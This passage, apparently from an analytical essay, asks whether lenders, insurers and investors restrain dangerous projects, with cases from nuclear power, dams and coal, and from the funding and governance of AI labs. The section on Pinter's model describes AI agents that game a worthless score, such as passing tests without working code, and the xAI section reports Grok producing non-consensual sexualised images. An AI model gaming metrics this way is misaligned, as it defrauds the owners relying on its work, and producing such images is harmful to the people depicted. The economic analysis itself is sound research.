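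Gilje found a similar result when commodity prices fell sharply in 1998 and 2008. The falls hit some companies much harder than others with similar debts because their mix of oil and gas was different. At the hardest-hit companies, the estimated chance of default rose from 3% to 44%, compared with 4% to 18% at the others. The harder-hit companies cut exploration relative to the rest, particularly if they had bank loans, debts due soon or strict financial covenants. None of the contracts Gilje examined limited exploration, so financial covenants may restrain risks that they do not explicitly restrict.

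Other tests of risk-shifting have produced conflicting results. Andrade and Kaplan found no unusually risky investments at 31 distressed companies, while Eisdorfer found that uncertainty led distressed companies to invest more, as the theory predicts. Gilje's study has the advantage of measuring risk directly, but it measures the risk of loss to investors, and a dry well can waste their money without hurting anyone outside the company.

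If lenders likewise pushed an AI developer to drop a speculative project, outsiders would be safer only if that project were more dangerous than what the developer did instead.

### When pollution becomes a lender's problem

Lenders take more interest in harm when the law can make them lose money over it. Loan contracts commonly require borrowers to obey environmental law, and some also require them to report or clean up pollution. Choy, Jiang and colleagues (2023) found that stricter public enforcement made lenders more likely to use these environmental covenants in loans to polluters and in loans secured on land or buildings. Contaminated land is poor collateral, so pollution could cost these lenders money.

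*Lenders' Environmental Monitoring* also found that the link between covenants and lenders' need for monitoring was stronger when default or regulatory action was more likely. Its results suggest that monitoring made borrowers less inclined to take environmental risks. So private lenders can reduce harm to outsiders, but they seem to add to public enforcement more than replace it, and a covenant to obey the law doesn't prevent harm that the law allows.

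Lenders can become less concerned about environmental risk when governments do. Erten and Ongena found that after the United States unexpectedly withdrew from the Paris climate agreement, banks made their interest rates less sensitive to borrowers' environmental risk in Republican states and in places that had not sued the federal government over the decision.

A ruling against Apex Oil shows what can happen when creditors have more to lose. American bankruptcy law lets a company escape many of its debts, and courts had often treated orders to clean up polluted sites as such debts. Taxpayers could end up paying, while lenders recovered more of their money. In July 2008 a federal court ruled that Apex still had to clean up a site it had contaminated before going bankrupt in the 1980s, which the company estimated would cost about $150 million. After the ruling, clean-up orders under one federal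 waste law generally survived bankruptcy, which left less for lenders.

Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2022), in *Environmental Liabilities, Creditors, and Corporate Pollution*, traced the ruling's effect on 721 listed companies. At companies close to default, heavily polluting plants cut their land and water releases of chemicals covered by the waste law by 19% to 21%, relative to other plants. At companies far from default, where the ruling hardly mattered to lenders, releases did not change significantly. Releases of chemicals outside the law did not change either, so the 2008 recession is unlikely to explain the result.

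After the ruling, the bonds of heavy polluters close to default fell in price, and the interest these companies paid rose by 0.39 percentage points. Chen and colleagues infer that creditors then pressed the companies to pollute less. The data cover prices and pollution but not what lenders asked for, and managers may have acted without being asked. Still, this is the best evidence here that financial pressure can protect outsiders, and that pressure depended on a court making pollution expensive for creditors.

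In the example, a rule like this would pay the victims before the lender who is owed 100. If the harm were 5,000, the lender's expected loss would rise from 0.80 to 1, and greater harm could not raise it further. To give lenders a larger stake, the law would have to make them pay damages beyond what they had lent. They would then charge more for risky loans or refuse them. For AI, even the weaker rule of paying victims first would require a clear legal duty to the people a model harmed and a claim that survived the developer's bankruptcy.

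### Pinter's model of a common loss

Some dangers threaten every investor at once, which might seem to give financiers a strong reason to prevent them. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models such a danger. Firms hand computing capacity to AI agents, systems that work with little supervision. An agent cares about its firm's profit but also about a score that is worthless to the owner, such as passing a software test without writing software that works. It therefore diverts some capacity from useful work to raising the score. The more capacity all the agents divert, the more likely a common loss that destroys part of the whole economy's output:

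*probability of the common loss = 1 − e^(−sensitivity × total diversion).*

Investors know that this loss would reduce their income, so they value AI capacity less than they otherwise would. But each investor is too small to affect the probability of the loss and treats it as fixed. Together they can install so much capacity that the loss becomes much more likely.

Suppose 1,000 firms each have an income of 1,000, and a single disaster would halve the income of all of them. One firm's expansion raises the probability of that disaster by 0.001 percentage points. The expected cost across all firms is 5, but the expanding firm bears only 0.005 of it. A lender that refused to finance the expansion would give up the interest and be hardly any safer, because its other borrowers would still face almost the same danger.

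In Pinter's version with one industry, a small coordinated cut in AI capacity can therefore make people better off, although a cut by one investor would achieve almost nothing. The result is not general, because in an example with two industries, more AI capacity in one reduces diversion in the other so much that the market invests too little.

"Market discipline" in Pinter's title means the effect of wages and product prices on AI agents, not the effect of lenders on firms. When agents divert capacity from useful work, firms have less AI work for their employees to build on, so they want fewer employees and wages fall. Cheaper labour makes the remaining useful AI work more profitable, which gives an agent that cares about profit as well as its score a reason to divert less. The danger of a common loss weakens this restraint because it threatens the profit but not the score.

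These opposing forces can lead the same economy to very different outcomes. With one illustrative set of numbers, agents divert about 3% of capacity in one outcome and about 87% in another. Under Pinter's formula, the probability of the common loss is roughly 14% in the first and almost 99% in the second. These figures are not forecasts, and when Pinter asked frontier AI models for plausible values, their central answers produced only one outcome, with relatively little diversion.

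The firms in this model are tiny, but only a few companies build frontier AI, and one of them could noticeably change the risk on its own, though it would still bear only a small part of the loss. A pension fund with shares in most large companies would bear more of the loss and might want all of them to be careful. But it would need many other shareholders to agree, and it has no financial stake in harm that doesn't affect its portfolio.

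In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) reach a similar conclusion by looking at the cost of checking AI's work. Using AI keeps getting cheaper, but checking its work still takes scarce human time. A firm can then profit from AI agents that nobody has properly checked, while other people bear part of the risk. Catalini and colleagues recommend liability rules that make firms pay for rare but extreme losses. Such rules would also give lenders a reason to ask about those losses, but only up to the amount they had lent.

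### Safety work or computing power

A developer that ran short of money would have to cut something, and safety work is easy to cut. Cohn and Wardlaw note that safety spending pays off slowly, and that serious accidents are too rare for managers to show investors what the money achieved. Wardlaw told The Safety Mag that companies with cash-flow problems often end up "servicing the debt at the expense of softer claims". Research on controlling future AI systems is a softer claim than computing power, which developers often buy under long contracts such as Anthropic's $44.9 billion commitment to Microsoft.

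Dismissing a safety team would save too little, compared with a commitment of that size, to rescue a developer in serious trouble. But a developer desperate for revenue could also take the chips that safety researchers use for experiments and use them to serve customers. It would have more reason to protect safety work that customers value, such as stopping a model from leaking their data, than work that protects outsiders. This is a prediction from other industries, since none of the studies of injuries, recalls or pollution covers AI developers.

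Having plenty of money does not guarantee care either. BP was highly profitable in 2005 when an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 workers, yet the US Chemical Safety Board partly blamed cost-cutting. In *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022) found that injury rates at American metal mines fell when a mine simply received more cash. But when metal prices rose, injuries and breaches of safety rules increased substantially, because time spent on safety meant giving up more valuable output.

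The hyperscalers resemble mines in a price boom, since they say customers want more computing than they can supply. Stopping work for safety could delay an AI developer's model, and a delay costs the most when demand is strong and rivals are close behind. Lenders would seldom ask for such a delay, because it would postpone the revenue meant to repay them.

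## When lenders refused hazardous projects

Financiers have sometimes refused to pay for nuclear reactors, dams and coal mines that threatened people who had no part in the deal. Their reasons matter for premise 4, because a bank that turns down a dam may be worried about the villages it would flood, about its own reputation or about getting its money back. The refusal also protects only the bank if the builder finds someone else to fund the same dam.

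### Insuring the first reactors

Congress first let American companies own nuclear reactors in 1954, and they soon asked who would pay for a major accident. Green (1973), in *Nuclear Power*, explains that insurers had no experience with reactors and would sell each plant only about $60 million of liability cover. That was about four times as much as any American industrial plant had been able to buy. But in 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that a severe accident could kill up to 3,400 people and cause up to $7 billion in property damage. Brookhaven assumed a very unlikely combination of failures, but the insurance would have covered less than 1% of that much damage.

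Insurers limited their potential losses by limiting coverage, but they still wanted to prevent accidents. In 1955 they told the government that strict licensing standards and an expert committee on reactor safety were essential to making reactors insurable. They wanted public regulation and did not expect to replace it with their own.

Executives from two companies that wanted to build reactors, the manufacturer Westinghouse and the Chicago utility Commonwealth Edison, told Congress that they could not risk a catastrophe that would bankrupt their companies. The New York utility Consolidated Edison planned a reactor without federal financial help, and in 1955 its president said that the lack of insurance would not delay the project. But a year later he said that the company would build the reactor and not put fuel in it until somebody had solved the insurance problem.

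No lender had to tell Consolidated Edison to hold back. It had valuable assets to lose, which is when Shavell's model predicts more care.

General Electric then told Congress that it would leave the nuclear power business unless legislation limited its financial risk. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 gave the industry that limit. Each large plant had to buy all the private insurance available, which was $60 million. The government would cover the next $500 million of claims, a figure that a congressional staff director had suggested because it was halfway between zero and a billion. Nobody would owe anything above the total of $560 million.

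Suppose a utility with assets of $1 billion had an accident that caused $7 billion of harm. Before the Act, claims could have taken all of those assets. Under the Act, its insurers would pay $60 million and the government $500 million, and victims would not receive the remaining $6.44 billion unless Congress voted to help them. The utility would lose its reactor but keep the rest of its assets.

Congress also wanted to ensure victims some compensation, and $560 million was more than many utilities could have paid. But an official of the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, testified that "we are trying to remove a roadblock". Green concludes that the main purpose was to protect the industry. The Act largely removed the deterrent effect of liability. Plant owners paid the government a fee for its cover, but the fee did not depend on how risky their plants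 were.

Green also points out that many of the same companies did extremely hazardous work for the government without comparable protection, which is a reason to doubt that fear of liability deterred them as much as they said. They may have asked for more from the nuclear programme because they knew how badly Congress wanted private reactors. Representative Chet Holifield opposed the bill in 1956 because he thought it would encourage companies to take undue risks with public safety. He wanted the government to build early reactors on its own remote sites.

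Owners therefore built reactors while others carried most of the financial risk. Safety depended largely on the Commission's licensing system, and by the end of 1972 no accident at an American nuclear power plant had harmed anyone outside the plant. Severe accidents are too rare for that record to show whether the Act made owners less careful.

Congress later moved the cost back to the industry. *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a draft report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes how owners of large reactors must now contribute if an accident at any one of them exhausts that reactor's insurance. By 1982 there were enough reactors for these pledged contributions to replace the government's cover. An owner can therefore lose money because of another owner's carelessness, which gives the industry a reason to police itself. *When Does Regulation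 by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) considers nuclear power as one of the precedents for insuring AI developers against catastrophe.

The total is still small compared with the damage from the worst accidents. According to the NRC's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, the pool has grown to more than $16 billion. Arceneaux and colleagues put the damage from the 2011 Fukushima accident at over $200 billion, so the pool would cover about 8% of the damage from a comparable disaster. The 1957 limit of $560 million was also 8% of Brookhaven's estimate of the worst property damage.

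### What lenders feared about nuclear power

The Act protected companies from accident claims but not from the cost of construction. In the 1970s the Washington Public Power Supply System, a group of public utilities in Washington State, began building five reactors, mainly with borrowed money. By 1981 its cost estimate had risen from about $4 billion to almost $24 billion, and demand for electricity was growing much more slowly than it had forecast.

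Local utilities had promised to pay for plants 4 and 5 whether or not they ever produced electricity. Bond investors relied on this promise and had little reason to ask whether the region needed the plants. The System abandoned both in January 1982, when it could no longer raise the money to continue. In June 1983 the state's supreme court ruled that the utilities in Washington had lacked the authority to make the promise. The following month the System defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds, then the largest municipal bond default in American history.

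The bondholders lost money even though no reactor had an accident. Their reluctance to lend more did reduce the risk of an accident, because the System finished only one of its five plants and an unfinished reactor can't release radiation. But they had not singled out the most dangerous designs. Plants 4 and 5 were especially vulnerable financially because, unlike the other three, they had no federal power agency backing their bonds.

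A danger to the public can still become a financial problem if it causes delays. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American regulators required expensive changes to reactors, including many under construction. On Long Island, a utility spent about $6 billion on the Shoreham reactor but never ran it commercially, largely because local and state officials doubted that people could get off the island in time and refused to cooperate with its evacuation plans. The utility's lenders could lose money because voters feared an accident, even if none happened.

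In 2007, the US Department of Energy (DOE) proposed rules for guaranteeing loans to new reactors. Six large banks, including Citigroup, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, replied that lenders would not provide long-term credit on workable terms without federal help. In *Comments in response to Notice of Proposed Rulemaking on Loan Guarantees* (Roy, Sauvage and colleagues, 2007), the banks said lenders were worried about lawsuits, political and regulatory delays, high costs and "another Shoreham". The banks did not mention the harm an accident could do to the public.

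The dispute was partly about whether lenders should have anything to lose. Suppose a reactor cost $10 billion and its owner borrowed $8 billion of that. The government proposed to guarantee 90% of the debt, so that lenders would have $800 million at risk and would examine the project carefully. The banks wanted all of the debt guaranteed. They argued that an experienced owner with at least $1 billion of its own money in the project would scrutinize it best, and that lenders would still care about their reputations. They also objected to the duties of care that the government wanted to impose on them.

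The banks were willing to let the guarantee end five to ten years after a reactor began operating, even though an accident could still happen while their loans were outstanding. This suggests that they mainly feared costs and delays during construction. Price-Anderson may partly explain why accidents worried them less, since it limited what the owner would have to pay victims.

The banks got most of what they had asked for. EESI (2007), an energy policy institute in Washington, reported that the final rules of October 2007 let the government guarantee an entire loan if the debt did not exceed 80% of the project's cost. The GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, listed the larger guarantee among the changes meant to attract lenders. A year later DOE (2008) announced that 17 power companies had applied for guarantees to build 14 nuclear plants.

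Loan guarantees could not make the plants cheap. Of the new reactors that companies proposed in those years, only the two at Vogtle in Georgia received guarantees under the programme and entered service. The government guaranteed about $12 billion of their debt. The reactors began operating in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late, and cost more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate. Capital markets had restrained nuclear power a great deal, but they did so because it was expensive and often late, not because it was dangerous. Where the government took over the lenders' risk, it also removed much of their reason to scrutinise the projects.

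### Sardar Sarovar and the World Bank

In 1985 the World Bank agreed to help finance the Sardar Sarovar dam on India's Narmada river. It had little reason to worry about repayment, because the Indian government owed the debt. The people at risk lived in the valley, where the reservoir would force at least 100,000 to move, many from tribal communities without formal title to their land. Their protests won support from environmental groups abroad and from politicians in countries that funded the Bank.

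In 1991 the Bank commissioned an independent review under Bradford Morse, a former head of the United Nations Development Programme. Morse presented the findings in June 1992. He said that the project had gone ahead without the data needed to judge its effects on people and the environment, according to the World Bank's *Morse Commission and Environmental Defense Fund Press Conferences* (1992). He also said that nobody had properly consulted the people affected, and that human and environmental concerns had come second to construction.

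The Bank nevertheless decided to keep lending and planned to check India's progress on resettlement in April 1993, according to Down To Earth's *World Bank to continue aid* (1992). Morse and Berger objected that the Bank's management was misrepresenting their findings. The letter from the Independent Review (1992) also pointed out that the Bank controlled only its own support for the dam and that India would decide whether to build it, a distinction that turned out to be important.

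At the end of March 1993, just before the progress check, India gave up the rest of the loan. Wade (2011), in *Muddy waters*, describes this as the first time the Bank ended an agreement on environmental or resettlement grounds. Other accounts say India cancelled the loan, which let it avoid publicly failing to meet the Bank's terms. Down To Earth's *Damning report* notes that those terms included steps as basic as identifying and resettling the displaced people. By then, India had borrowed $151.5 million for the dam. The Bank later admitted that it had not followed its own environmental guidelines.

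This is unusually good evidence that a lender can make its loans conditional on limiting harm to outsiders. The Bank's conditions addressed that harm directly. It was under pressure to protect its reputation, but it was not afraid of losing the money. However, the conditions applied only as long as India wanted the loan, and Indian governments were willing to pay for the dam themselves.

India's Supreme Court later had more power over construction than the Bank. It stopped work in 1995, after the valley's protest movement brought a case, and in 2000 allowed the dam to rise in stages, subject to progress on resettlement and environmental protection. The dam reached its full planned height in 2017. Campaigners say many families still had not received the land or money they were due. The Bank's withdrawal did not shrink the project, and there is little sign that it improved resettlement.

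The dispute led the Bank to create an Inspection Panel in 1993 to hear complaints from people harmed by its projects. The panel covers only projects the Bank is involved in, so a government that pays for its own dam avoids this scrutiny too.

### Three Gorges

The Three Gorges dam on the Yangtze displaced about 1.3 million people. China never depended on the World Bank for the project; the Bank took part in a feasibility study in the 1980s but did not finance construction. In 1996 the US Export-Import Bank, which helps foreign customers buy American goods, declined to support the dam because it lacked evidence that the project would meet its environmental guidelines.

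The Chinese government raised much of the money from a charge on electricity across most of the country. It also used income from an existing dam downstream, domestic bonds, and loans from the state-owned China Development Bank. Export agencies in Germany, Canada and other countries supported sales of turbines and other equipment. General Electric, an American company, won part of the turbine work through its Canadian business despite the American refusal.

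Some foreign investors may have helped pay for the Three Gorges Dam without choosing to. Investment banks sold China Development Bank's bonds abroad in the 1990s, and buyers could not tell whether their money went to the dam or freed other funds for it. A bank achieves little by refusing to lend to a project if it also lends to the project's sponsor for general purposes.

The Three Gorges Dam was funded much as a cash-rich company funds its own projects, except that electricity customers could not refuse to pay. The case shows only that foreign lenders could not stop or visibly shrink a project that a large state was determined to build. We don't know whether they could have improved resettlement by lending with conditions attached.

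### Adani's smaller coal mine

The Indian conglomerate Adani first planned to spend A$16.5 billion on the Carmichael mine in Queensland, Australia, and a railway to carry its coal to the coast. At full size, the mine would have produced 60 million tonnes a year. Environmental groups campaigned against it because burning the coal would release carbon dioxide and the railway could open the surrounding Galilee Basin to other mines.

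More than 30 banks and other lenders did not finance Adani's Carmichael coal mine, according to The Conversation's *Adani's new mini version of its mega mine*. Firstpost's *Adani to fully fund its troubled coal mine and rail project* reported that banks had backed away from new coal mines under pressure from investors worried about climate change. Banks had a commercial reason for caution too, since a mine that takes decades to repay its cost is a bad investment if countries soon stop buying coal. The Queensland government also vetoed about A$900 million of federal funding for the mine's railway, according to Mining Weekly's *India’s Adani to fully fund scaled-down Carmichael mine*.

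In November 2018, Adani announced that it would pay for the whole project from the group's own resources and build a smaller mine and a shorter railway with a narrower track (Adani, 2018).

| | Original plan | Self-financed plan, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | A$16.5 billion | about A$2 billion |
| Coal per year at the start | up to 40 million tonnes | 10 to 15 million tonnes |
| Coal per year later | 60 million tonnes | 27.5 million tonnes |

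The cost fell by 88% and the planned output by 54%. Burning a tonne of this coal releases roughly two tonnes of carbon dioxide, so coal from the smaller mine would release about 65 million tonnes less a year than under the original plan. The overall reduction would be smaller if power stations bought coal from other mines instead. Adani also said that the new plan reduced its risks and kept operating costs low, so it might have preferred a smaller start even if banks had been more willing to lend.

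Carmichael is the best example here of how finance can affect safety indirectly. Lenders left Adani to build what it could afford, which was much less than it had wanted, but they did not persuade it to mine coal in a less harmful way. The mine exported its first coal at the end of 2021.

The reduction may not be permanent. Adani kept its approval for a much larger mine, and profits from the first stage could help pay for the next. Tim Buckley, a critic of the project, told Fortune (2018) that even a mine producing 10 million tonnes a year could enable up to 300 million tonnes from the basin.

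"Self-financed" may also overstate Carmichael's independence from lenders. The Adani Group had large debts, so some of its resources may have come from lenders who would have refused to finance Carmichael itself. A company can fund a project without relying on lenders to that project while still relying on lenders to the company as a whole, as Alphabet does when it sells bonds for general corporate purposes.

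### The Equator Principles

Banks began setting common rules for hazardous projects well before Carmichael. In 2003 ten banks adopted the Equator Principles, which they based on the environmental and social policies of the International Finance Corporation, the part of the World Bank Group that finances private companies. More than a hundred other financial institutions later adopted the principles.

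A bank first classifies a project by the harm it could do. For the most hazardous projects, the borrower must assess the risks, consult the people affected, set up a way for them to complain and write a plan to reduce the damage. An independent expert reviews the work. The bank then makes compliance with the plan a covenant of the loan and requires regular reports.

A safety promise to outsiders becomes a promise to the lender, who can enforce it, and this is very close to what premise 4 requires. But the principles mainly cover project finance and loans for a specific project. A company that funds a project with its own cash or general-purpose bonds doesn't have to follow them.

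There is little evidence that the Equator Principles change outcomes. Bert Scholtens and Lammertjan Dam found in 2007 that banks that had adopted the principles had better social and environmental policies than other banks. The principles may have improved the banks, or more responsible banks may have been more likely to sign. To learn whether people near the projects are safer, researchers would have to compare injuries, pollution or resettlement at similar projects with and without a lender that had adopted the principles. Banks publish little about the loans they refuse, and a developer may improve a plan before any bank sees it, so the principles could have more benefits than the public record shows.

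The Dakota Access oil pipeline in the United States exposed two weaknesses in the principles. Most of the 17 banks that lent $2.5 billion for it had adopted them. The Standing Rock Sioux Tribe objected that the pipeline threatened its water supply and that nobody had consulted it properly, but at the time the principles largely accepted compliance with national law as sufficient in rich countries. In 2017 ING, BNP Paribas and DNB sold their shares of the loan after protests. Other investors took their place, and the pipeline opened that June. After selling, the three banks could no longer use the loan to press for changes.

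Banks later strengthened the rules on consultation and climate risk. But membership is voluntary, and in 2024 Citigroup, JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Wells Fargo withdrew as signatories, though they said they would still take the principles into account.

### What gave lenders leverage

Lenders had the most leverage over hazards when they could examine and finance a project separately from the borrower's other activities. The World Bank could set conditions for one dam in India and stop funding it while still lending to the country for other purposes. A data centre can also be financed separately, with its own owner and loan, but the danger comes from the models that its tenants develop there. If a lender to the Hyperion data centre objected to one of Meta's models, Meta could train it in another building.

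Refusal was also easier because people could see the hazard in advance. An engineer can draw the edge of a reservoir on a map and count the villages inside it, and Carmichael's planned output gave a fair idea of its emissions. A developer may not know what a frontier model can do until it has trained and tested it, and by then the lenders have paid for the computers. A data centre also looks the same whether or not one of its tenants is building something dangerous.

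Morse could judge Sardar Sarovar against the World Bank's own resettlement policy, and the Equator banks borrowed their standards from an institution with long experience of large projects. Under those standards, a bank could already ask how a data centre would affect water supplies, local air and nearby residents. Banks have no similarly established standard for deciding when an AI model is too dangerous to finance, so each would have to set its own limit and risk losing the business to a less cautious rival.

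Campaigners gave lenders a reason to avoid harm to outsiders that would not otherwise have affected the lenders. People in the Narmada valley found allies in the countries that funded the World Bank, and opponents of Carmichael could tell each bank's customers what the bank was being asked to support. Campaigners can put similar pressure on the banks behind a data centre. But local opponents are more likely to object to its noise or its use of water and electricity than to a model whose effects may occur on another continent. A developer could satisfy them by moving the data centre without changing the model.

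None of this stopped builders that had another source of money. India and China could raise public funds, whereas Adani could afford only a fraction of its original plan. This suggests that a refusal by lenders would restrain Oracle or Applied Digital far more than Microsoft. OpenAI and Anthropic depend on outside money, but a cautious investor can stop them only if the others also refuse.

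## What AI's investors and insurers have asked for

If having to raise money made AI developers more careful about harming outsiders, the labs that depend on investors should have faced more demands for safety than Google or Meta. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have raised hundreds of billions of dollars between them, often from a few large backers who could have refused to invest. Most of those negotiations were private, but the investor conditions that have become public mainly concern ownership and returns.

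### Loans, credit ratings and share prices

No publicly known loan agreement, bond document or rating report ties an AI company's borrowing terms to how dangerous its models are. Such a clause may still exist, since OpenAI arranged a $4 billion credit line with banks in 2024 and Anthropic a $2.5 billion one in 2025, and neither published the full contract. But the press did report other demands from lenders, such as faster repayment and compliance with chip-export rules.

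Investors could also show concern by selling. If they expected dangerous models to cost them money, the price of an AI company's shares or bonds should fall after a safety incident. No study appears to have measured this across a set of incidents, and doing so would be hard. OpenAI has no listed shares, Anthropic has had them only since November 2026, and at a company as large as Alphabet, other news easily makes the effect of one incident hard to isolate.

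In February 2023 Alphabet lost about $100 billion of market value in a day after an advertisement showed its Bard chatbot getting a fact about a space telescope wrong. This is the best-known fall in a company's value after an AI mistake. Investors were worried that Google was falling behind Microsoft and OpenAI, and safety had little to do with it. Such a reaction encourages a company to catch up quickly, which may make it less careful.

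Anthropic's valuation rose while one independent assessment of its safety practices got worse. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a newsletter article, the rating organisation SaferAI cut Anthropic's risk management score from 2.2 to 1.9 in October 2024, because the company had replaced measurable safety thresholds with vaguer ones, and cut it again to 1.7 a year later. In February 2026 Anthropic removed a commitment to pause development from its safety policy, and in the same month it raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. Weakening the policy did not visibly make it harder to raise money, though investors may have disagreed with SaferAI, and any discount for risk would be hard to see in a company growing so fast.

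### Shareholder votes on AI

Shareholders of a listed American company can put proposals to a vote at its annual meeting. Most proposals are advisory, so the board may ignore them even if a majority votes in favor. Glass Lewis, a firm that advises investors on how to vote, reported in *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) that average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026.

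Founders' votes make support at Alphabet and Meta look lower than it was among other shareholders. The last column below estimates that support, assuming the founders voted against every proposal and all shareholders voted.

| Proposal | Company | 2025 | 2026 | 2026, without founders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report on data centres and climate goals | Amazon | 20.1% | 18.4% | no founder control |
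| | Alphabet | not given | 7.4% | about 16% |
| | Meta | not given | 6.9% | about 18% |
| Report on risks from using outside data in AI | Alphabet | 12.4% | 12.3% | about 26% |
| | Meta | 9.9% | 10.2% | about 26% |
| Make the audit committee responsible for AI | Alphabet | not given | 3.7% | about 8% |

Without the founders' votes, support for the climate proposal was about the same at all three companies. Founder control therefore explains why the raw figures differ, but not why the proposals failed. By the same calculation, about two-thirds of the other shareholders at Alphabet and Meta wanted to abolish the founders' extra votes, so they were willing to oppose management on some questions, though much less so on AI.

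None of the AI proposals in the table addresses catastrophic misuse or loss of control. The proposal on outside data, from the National Legal and Policy Center, did mention risks to "public welfare" as well as to the companies' finances. Glass Lewis suggests that shareholders are reluctant to overrule a board unless the proposal identifies a clear problem and a sensible remedy. A shareholder who worries about AI could reasonably have doubted that an audit committee was the right body to oversee it.

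Other kinds of proposal also received little support. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The 2026 Proxy Season* (2026) reports that only about 7% of all proposals put to a vote that year won a majority. Companies can also now keep proposals off the ballot more easily. In 2025 Amazon asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, to agree that it could exclude twelve proposals. The SEC's staff agreed on five, and four of the twelve went to a vote. The staff stopped reviewing such requests for the 2026 season, and none of the seven proposals that Amazon wanted to exclude reached the ballot.

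Alphabet and Meta received these proposals because they are listed companies, regardless of how they paid for their data centres. Private labs face no such votes. Outside shareholders have therefore made more public requests about AI at the companies that were self-funded for longest than at OpenAI, which has always needed investors. Most shareholders voted against the proposals, however.

### What OpenAI's investors required

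Investors had great leverage over OpenAI in 2025 and used it to change who owned the company and how it shared its profits. A non-profit controlled OpenAI, and its early backers' returns were capped. When SoftBank agreed in March 2025 to lead a $40 billion investment, the terms allowed the total to fall to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. Investors in an earlier round had also negotiated a right to ask for their money back if the company failed to convert.

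OpenAI completed the restructuring that October. Its business became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose, and ordinary shares replaced the capped returns. Investors had influenced this change by making $20 billion conditional on it. They could have attached a safety condition to the same money, but no such condition is public.

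The safety conditions on OpenAI's restructuring came from a government. OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object, because the restructuring affected a charity's assets. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that California's attorney general obtained a memorandum that lets a safety committee of the non-profit halt the release of a model, even one that meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. The non-profit can also appoint and remove every director of the business.

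Investors contributed to this result, though probably not on purpose. They insisted on a restructuring, which required approval that the attorneys general could withhold. Google did not need permission to reorganise a charity, so its regulators had no such approval to withhold.

It is unclear how effective the committee's power is. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, or somebody he designates normally decides whether a model is safe enough to release, and the committee has to step in to block a release. Stokel-Walker quotes the tax scholar Ellen Aprill, who thinks the arrangement is stronger than earlier proposals but worries that many of the non-profit's directors also sit on the board of the business.

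In November 2023 OpenAI's board tried to use its power over the company by dismissing Altman. He returned four days later, after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors, and most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review concluded that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not a concern about safety. Investors therefore helped to defeat the people who would have made a safety decision, though the dismissal itself was not one. According to a paper described in Fortune (2026), the directors themselves were to blame, because they put investors at risk and left OpenAI less safe than before.

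Microsoft once came closer than other investors to sharing responsibility for safety, when it and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to approve major releases. The New York Times reported in 2024 that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 with users in India without the board's approval, and Microsoft confirmed this. Microsoft's apparent motive was to improve its own search engine.

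### xAI's $20 billion round

xAI raised money in the middle of a scandal about its product. In late December 2025 users of the social network X began asking xAI's chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs, and it often complied. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children. The people in the photographs had usually not agreed to any of this, so the harm fell on third parties and was easy to see.

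On 6 January 2026 xAI announced that it had raised $20 billion, $5 billion more than its target. No investor is known to have withdrawn or to have publicly asked for changes to Grok. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because investors had probably agreed to most of the terms before the scandal began, might have broken a contract by leaving, and could have complained in private.

Governments acted openly, with Indonesia and Malaysia blocking Grok and regulators in Britain, California and the European Union opening investigations. In January xAI limited image generation on X to paying users, then said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes. In February SpaceX bought xAI at a higher valuation than in xAI's January funding round.

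### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic designed its November 2026 share sale so that the new shareholders could not control the company. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which American companies file before selling shares to the public, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the directors, and a company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders holds a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. The trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic.

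The public can buy only Class A shares in Anthropic, which never carry more than 49.9% of the votes, however many exist. Strategic partners such as Amazon and Google mainly hold shares with no votes, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Public shareholders can decide a vote only if most of the founders can't agree, because the founders' votes then split in the same proportion as the Class A votes.

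Suppose Anthropic's directors want to delay a model for six months of safety tests, at a cost of $10 billion in lost sales. Shareholders in an ordinary company could elect new directors who would release it. Anthropic's public shareholders could not, even if all of them objected to the delay. But they would also be unable to replace directors who wanted to release a dangerous model.

Which of these matters more depends on whether the trustees and founders are more careful than investors would be. Anthropic argues in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that becoming a public benefit corporation allows directors to weigh the public interest but does not make them accountable to the public, a problem the trust is meant to address. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the trust has no authority over strategy or daily management, so its main power is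 choosing directors. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

The filing also doesn't make clear who would decide whether to release a powerful but dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, had not seen any explicit requirement that the board make that decision. According to the experts in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), the company also has wide leeway in judging whether it is benefiting society.

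Investors accepted all this. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion from the share sale and another $26 billion privately. Shareholders may have had little financial reason to demand votes. Lichtenberg cites the economist Jay Ritter's finding that technology companies that listed since 1980 with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while single-class companies did slightly worse than comparable stocks.

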